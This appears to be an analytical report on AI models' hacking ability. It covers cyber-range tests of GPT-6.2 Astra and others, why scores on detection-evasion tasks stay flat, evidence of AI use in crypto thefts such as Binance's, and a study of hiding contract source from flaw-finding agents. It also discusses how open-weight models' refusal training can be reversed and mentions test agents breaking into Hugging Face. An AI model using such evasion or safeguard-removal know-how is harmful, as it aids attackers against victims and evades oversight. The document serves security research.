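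The AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, comes closer to a well-built company network. Security specialists reviewed the design, and no one deliberately added a way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute tested three models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 and was stopped on the 12th by a fault in the test equipment, and Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

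Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), there was still no security team watching, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

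Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time the equipment worked. Their scores on the Evasion tasks differed by one point. The improvements that let Astra break into an unmonitored network apparently did very little to improve its ability to avoid detection, at least the parts of that ability that Irregular tests.

AISI has also tested models on a staging copy of one of its own systems. AISI says the copy had exactly the same detection systems as the live one, and that every model found flaws worth fixing. Unlike a cyber range with no monitoring, a setup like this could show how often an agent's work raises an alert.

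### Why the Evasion scores are flat

One plausible reason is poor feedback, which also holds back human intruders. An agent that fails an Evasion task may learn only that it didn't get the flag, not which action got it detected. This fits Sol's first report, in which the model solved every Evasion task at least once but succeeded only 56% of the time overall. Evidently, it couldn't reliably tell which approaches would work.

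The costs don't settle the matter. Irregular calculated GPT-5.2-Codex's cost per success by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. Multiplying this by the success rate gives the average cost of a run:

| Domain | Cost per success | Success rate | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research | $5.90 | 80% | $4.72 |
| Evasion | $17.90 | 49% | $8.77 |
| Network attacks | $32.80 | 79% | $25.91 |

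An Evasion run cost about a third as much as a network attack. The agent may have stopped early, perhaps because it wrongly believed it was undetected, or the Evasion tasks may just be shorter. Records of the failed runs would show which explanation is right, but Irregular keeps them private.

Safety training might also lower the scores. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some hacking requests, and its GPT-5.2 addendum lists "evasive" exploit guidance among the things its safeguards should restrict. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with its default protections, and 92% with the wider access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders.

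Refusals like these probably didn't affect Irregular's tests, though, because Astra scored 100% on exploitation and network attacks. Irregular also states that it tested Sol without the protections used in the public version. Safety training could have lowered only the evasion scores, since Astra's training put special weight on respecting security restrictions. But it would also have to have cancelled out each new model's gains almost exactly since December 2025, which seems unlikely.

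The scores may reflect a few unusual tasks more than evasion in general. If there are seven Evasion tasks, the two that Astra never solved account for 29 of the 48 points it lost. Those two might depend on a skill that has little to do with stealth, such as reacting within seconds, which Irregular identified as a weakness in both GPT-5.4 and Sol. If so, a model could get much better at avoiding detection in most situations and still score no more than 71%.

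The unsolved tasks probably account for much of the gap between Astra's score of nearly 50% and 75%. But Astra also failed about a quarter of the time on the other five tasks, though it never failed in the other two domains. Poor feedback is the most likely reason for those failures, though the evidence is indirect. Irregular could test this by running the same tasks twice, once with the alerts hidden and once with the agent able to see them. If the scores rose sharply when the agent could see the alerts, feedback would be the main obstacle. Running the tasks with a version of Astra that had no refusal training would show how much the safety training affects its scores.

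## What is known of AI use in real attacks

In the tests described so far, the researchers know that a model did the work because they ran the model themselves. Anthropic never tried an exploit on a live blockchain, so its simulated thefts took no real money. After a real theft, investigators can read the attacker's transactions and perhaps recover some malicious code, but they can rarely tell who or what wrote it. Companies and journalists have still blamed AI for several attacks, though the strength of their evidence varies widely.

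### Logs, traces and timing

The strongest evidence of AI use in an attack is a log of what someone asked a model to do and what the model did. The company that hosts the model may have one, and so may a victim whose own AI tools the attacker used. Traces, which are features of the attack code that are more common in a model's writing than in a person's, are weaker evidence. Timing is weaker still, because it shows only that a type of attack became more common while models were getting better at it.

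| Case | Evidence of AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Agents in a hacking test broke in | Logs |
| Binance, October 2026 | Victim found that the thieves used its internal AI tool | Logs, for one step |
| Chainalysis, October 2026 | Victim blames an AI agent | Statement only |
| Balancer, November 2025 | Debugging lines in the attack contract | Traces |
| Truebit and other contracts without published source, 2026 | Thefts as models improved | Timing |
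| Malware stored on blockchains, 2026 | Rise as open models improved | Timing |
| KelpDAO and Liquid Network, 2026 | None known | None |

The Hugging Face break-in has the best evidence grade, but it was an accident during a test, not a crime. Logs of real crimes are harder to get. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no log with any developer, so the lack of logs for most thefts is weak evidence of how often thieves use AI.

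### Binance's own AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It was the largest crypto theft in history, according to *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) by Chainalysis, a company that traces money on blockchains.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed the malware and replaced his computer and credentials, but by then the attackers knew who his colleagues were. In September, a fake company offered a second engineer a job and, after several interviews, had him download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later,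 they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

Binance could presumably check its own records of the AI tool, so it was well placed to know that the attackers had used it. How they used it is much less clear. The tool may have run commands for them, or it may only have answered questions about who managed which system. Either way, AI helped with one step of a five-month operation, and Constantin reports no role for it in the interviews or the final script.

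As at KelpDAO, the last check accepted a genuine signature. On Ethereum, the thieves submitted valid signed authorisations that let a Binance account run their code, according to Chainalysis. If an AI tool can act on other people's systems, a company also has to decide the tool's permissions as carefully as an employee's, because anyone who takes over an authorised user's computer may be able to use them.

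The thieves could no longer hide the theft once they moved the money. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. Companies that issue digital dollars began freezing the stolen ones 54 minutes after the first withdrawals, and by 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds had been frozen or intercepted. The FBI and Chainalysis attribute the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies involvement.

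That week, Chainalysis reported that an outsider had used "offensive agentic techniques" to get into some of its internal systems and had seen customers' names and email addresses (Muncaster, 2026, *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*). It said the breach was unrelated to the Binance theft. The company may well be right that an agent was used, but its statement doesn't include the records that led it to this conclusion. A victim normally sees only the requests that reach its servers. Fast and varied requests suggest automation, but ordinary scripts can also send requests quickly.

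### Debugging lines in the Balancer attack

The suspicion that the Balancer attacker used AI comes from the contract deployed for the theft. It contained instructions that print messages for a programmer during testing. Programmers usually delete these from a finished contract because they add to the cost of running it, but language models often leave them in. Halborn therefore suggested that the attacker had copied part of the contract directly from a model. Gizmodo (2025) reports that Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, also raised the possibility of AI use in a television interview, but the article gives no further evidence.

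How much the lines prove depends on how often people leave them in as well. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a model and a person are equally likely to have written the contract. If 30% of attack contracts copied from models contain such lines, and 10% of those written by people do, the probability that a model wrote this one rises to

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

If people leave them in 20% of the time, it rises only to 60%. No known study gives the real rates.

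Even if a model wrote the contract, somebody still had to find the flaw. Balancer's code had been in use since 2021 and had passed many audits. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) attributes the theft to increasingly sophisticated attackers, who look for obscure arithmetic errors now that easy flaws are scarce. Halborn also found signs that the attacker was experienced. The attacker funded the operation with 100 ether from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide their origin, and Halborn thinks this money may have come from earlier thefts.

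All of this would fit an experienced thief who had a model write some routine code, or one who forgot to tidy up. Halborn's post is also not the most reliable guide to the incident, because it mainly blames a faulty access check, whereas Balancer and Trail of Bits blame the rounding error. Later papers that cite Halborn for AI's role in the theft add no independent evidence.

### Thefts from contracts without published source

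In June 2026, Chainalysis reported that attackers had stolen at least $36.7 million over six months from projects whose contracts had no published source code. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that the company linked these thefts to AI. Decompilers can turn a contract's bytecode into something like source code, which a language model can then search for flaws. An attacker who combines these steps could scan thousands of contracts and rank them by likely profit, whereas a skilled person might previously have needed days for one.

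This explains how AI could have helped, but BeInCrypto cites no direct trace of a model in any of the thefts. The amounts are also weak evidence of a trend. One theft, from the computing project Truebit on 8 January, accounts for $26.2 million, or 71% of the total. BeInCrypto shows four thefts, while Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* mentions five. According to Crowdfund Insider, blockchain finance lost more than $1 billion over the same period, mostly from contracts with published source code. The thefts that Chainalysis singled out therefore made up less than 4% of the losses.

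Chainalysis' best argument is that the Truebit thief's address had taken 5 ether from a project called Sparkle twelve days before the Truebit theft. Chainalysis concluded that the thief was searching methodically through contracts with and without published source code. That seems plausible, but people can do this without a language model.

The SCONE-bench results from May are some evidence that an AI agent did not carry out the Truebit theft alone. Of the Anthropic models tested, only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit Truebit, and both were released after the theft. Another company's model might have succeeded, as might an older model with a better harness or a skilled person's help. But if AI was involved, the attacker probably did more than run an ordinary agent on a list of contracts.

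### Other causes of the rise in thefts

Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programmes for blockchain projects, says new AI models caused the rise in thefts in 2026. The total amount stolen can't show whether this is right, because a few thefts dominate it. Binance lost nearly five times the $1.316 billion that CertiK counted for the first half of the year. That theft depended on stolen credentials and months of deception by a group the FBI links to a state. KelpDAO's loss was equal to 22% of CertiK's half-year total and came from corrupted data and reliance on one verifier.

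Faulty code causes some of the largest losses. In September, hackers withdrew $320 million in bitcoin from Liquid Network, a separate ledger linked to Bitcoin, according to Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026). An error in Liquid's software let them create unbacked tokens and exchange them for real bitcoin. The hackers called themselves "whitehats", meaning hackers who break in to help, and returned 85%, but $47 million was still missing days later. Nobody can tell from the error alone whether a person or an AI model found it.

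Counting thefts would test Immunefi's view better than adding up dollars. If models have made searching for flaws cheaper, thefts through code flaws should rise faster than thefts through stolen keys, and more of them should come from old contracts with long-standing flaws. Truebit and Balancer fit this pattern because their flawed code dated from 2021. But two cases are too few to show a trend, and thefts from old contracts could rise simply because there are more such contracts every year. A fair comparison would count thefts per contract among contracts of the same age and value, and no known count does this.

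### Malware that somebody noticed

Some attackers now use a blockchain to store malicious code meant to run on other computers. Defenders can shut down an ordinary server, but nobody can easily delete an old blockchain entry. The entries are also public, so investigators can study them later.

According to Claims Journal's *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026), open-source AI is making it easier to hide code this way. A 440% rise means 5.4 times as many cases, but the numbers may be small. Chainalysis' *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026) identifies just over 15 such campaigns. If that is the number that grew by 440%, there were only about three before. The evidence for a link to AI is again mostly timing, and attackers copying each other could produce the same rise.

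Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all publish reports on how attackers use AI. Anthropic has found that AI can now perform advanced attack steps for hackers with little skill, according to BeInCrypto. A developer is well placed to discover this about the models it hosts. But these reports can't show how often AI-written malware avoids detection, because they cover only attacks that someone noticed. If defenders catch 30 of 100 malicious programs, they can describe those 30 but don't know that the other 70 exist.

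Detection had mixed results in the thefts from Binance and KelpDAO, though no known evidence links the malware in either case to an AI model. In the KelpDAO case, security software missed the malware on a LayerZero developer's laptop. Binance caught the June infection, but the September one still gave the attackers working access on 20 October. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, according to Constantin. If each was a separate attempted theft and the October theft was the only success, Binance stopped 98% of the attempts but still lost $6.3 billion.

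### Whether hiding the source code helps

If agents can scan published code so cheaply, a project might want to keep its source private. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much this would help. They gave three models 387 contracts from SCONE-bench that attackers had already exploited, and asked for the cause of each flaw. Each model had one run of up to 45 minutes per contract. A complete answer might need two facts, for instance that anyone can make themselves the owner and that the owner can then take a deposit.

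The researchers also tested their own defence, DeLLMGuard. It keeps the source code public but at a different address from the one users deal with, and puts extra contracts in between, so an agent first has to work out how the addresses are connected. The project's auditors receive a map of these connections.

These are the results for the 341 contracts that weren't behind a proxy, with costs calculated from the researchers' minimum estimates:

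| | Source public | Source withheld | DeLLMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws explained by GLM-5.2 | 109 | 46 | 44 |
| Flaws explained by GPT-5.5 | 96 | 31 | 12 |
| Flaws explained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 25 | 11 |
| Success rate, all models | 24.8% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Computing cost per success | $1.19 | $5.84 | $7.34 |

Withholding the source prevented about 60% of the successes, but it adds little cost compared with what an attacker could steal. Every contract in this test had a flaw. If only one contract in a thousand has one, as Gervais and Zhou assumed, the cost per success rises to about $1,200 with public source and $5,800 without it. The Truebit theft was worth about 4,500 times the higher figure. An attacker would also have to turn the explanation into a working exploit, which the researchers deliberately didn't test.

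The success rates may also understate the danger, because a partial answer can be enough for an attacker who can experiment. Even without the source code, the models found at least a partial answer in 23% of runs. The models may also have recognised some famous contracts from their published code. If so, hiding the code lowered the success rates partly by preventing that recognition, and it might protect a contract that nobody has robbed yet less than these figures suggest.

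DeLLMGuard's advantage over withholding the source is less certain. When the researchers explained the defence to GPT-5.5, its successes rose from 12 to 32, almost the same as the 31 it had when the source was withheld. GLM-5.2's successes fell from 44 to 35, so the explanation didn't help every model. In the main test, no agent retrieved the published source, so it was effectively hidden from them. Volunteers who look for flaws without the project's map would face some of the same difficulty.

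The main drawback of keeping source code secret is losing the volunteers who would study it. Several of the robbed projects in Chainalysis' June report had excluded their unpublished contracts from bug bounties, so outsiders had neither the source code nor a reward for studying them. Chainalysis recommends publishing all source code, extending bounties to cover it and monitoring contracts as they run. Publishing code doesn't guarantee its safety, since Balancer's flaw survived for four years in code that anyone could read. Keeping the source private might slightly reduce the number of attackers for a project that has already paid for good audits and a generous bounty, but it is a poor substitute for them.

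### Who can use capable models

Developers try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, and OpenAI gives approved defenders wider access to GPT-6 Astra than it gives the public. Such limits on access can't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run privately. The developer can't monitor or withdraw these copies, and users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When the AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models in mid-2026, their safeguards barely hindered the testers.

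GLM-5.2 was the better of the two, and it was also the model that explained the most flaws when tested in the DeLLMGuard study. On AISI's short hacking tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

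Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models in mid-October were about level with closed models from mid-March to mid-April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, so open-weight models may now be close to them. However, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its own measurements whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump those two made.

Price is a smaller barrier than it was. At list prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek made the least progress of the three, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

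These gaps measure how well models break in but not how well they avoid detection. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and no known public test gives evasion scores for open-weight models. Closed models have barely improved on Irregular's Evasion tasks since December 2025, which has given open-weight models time to catch up. Open-weight models may be less than six months behind on evasion, or already level.
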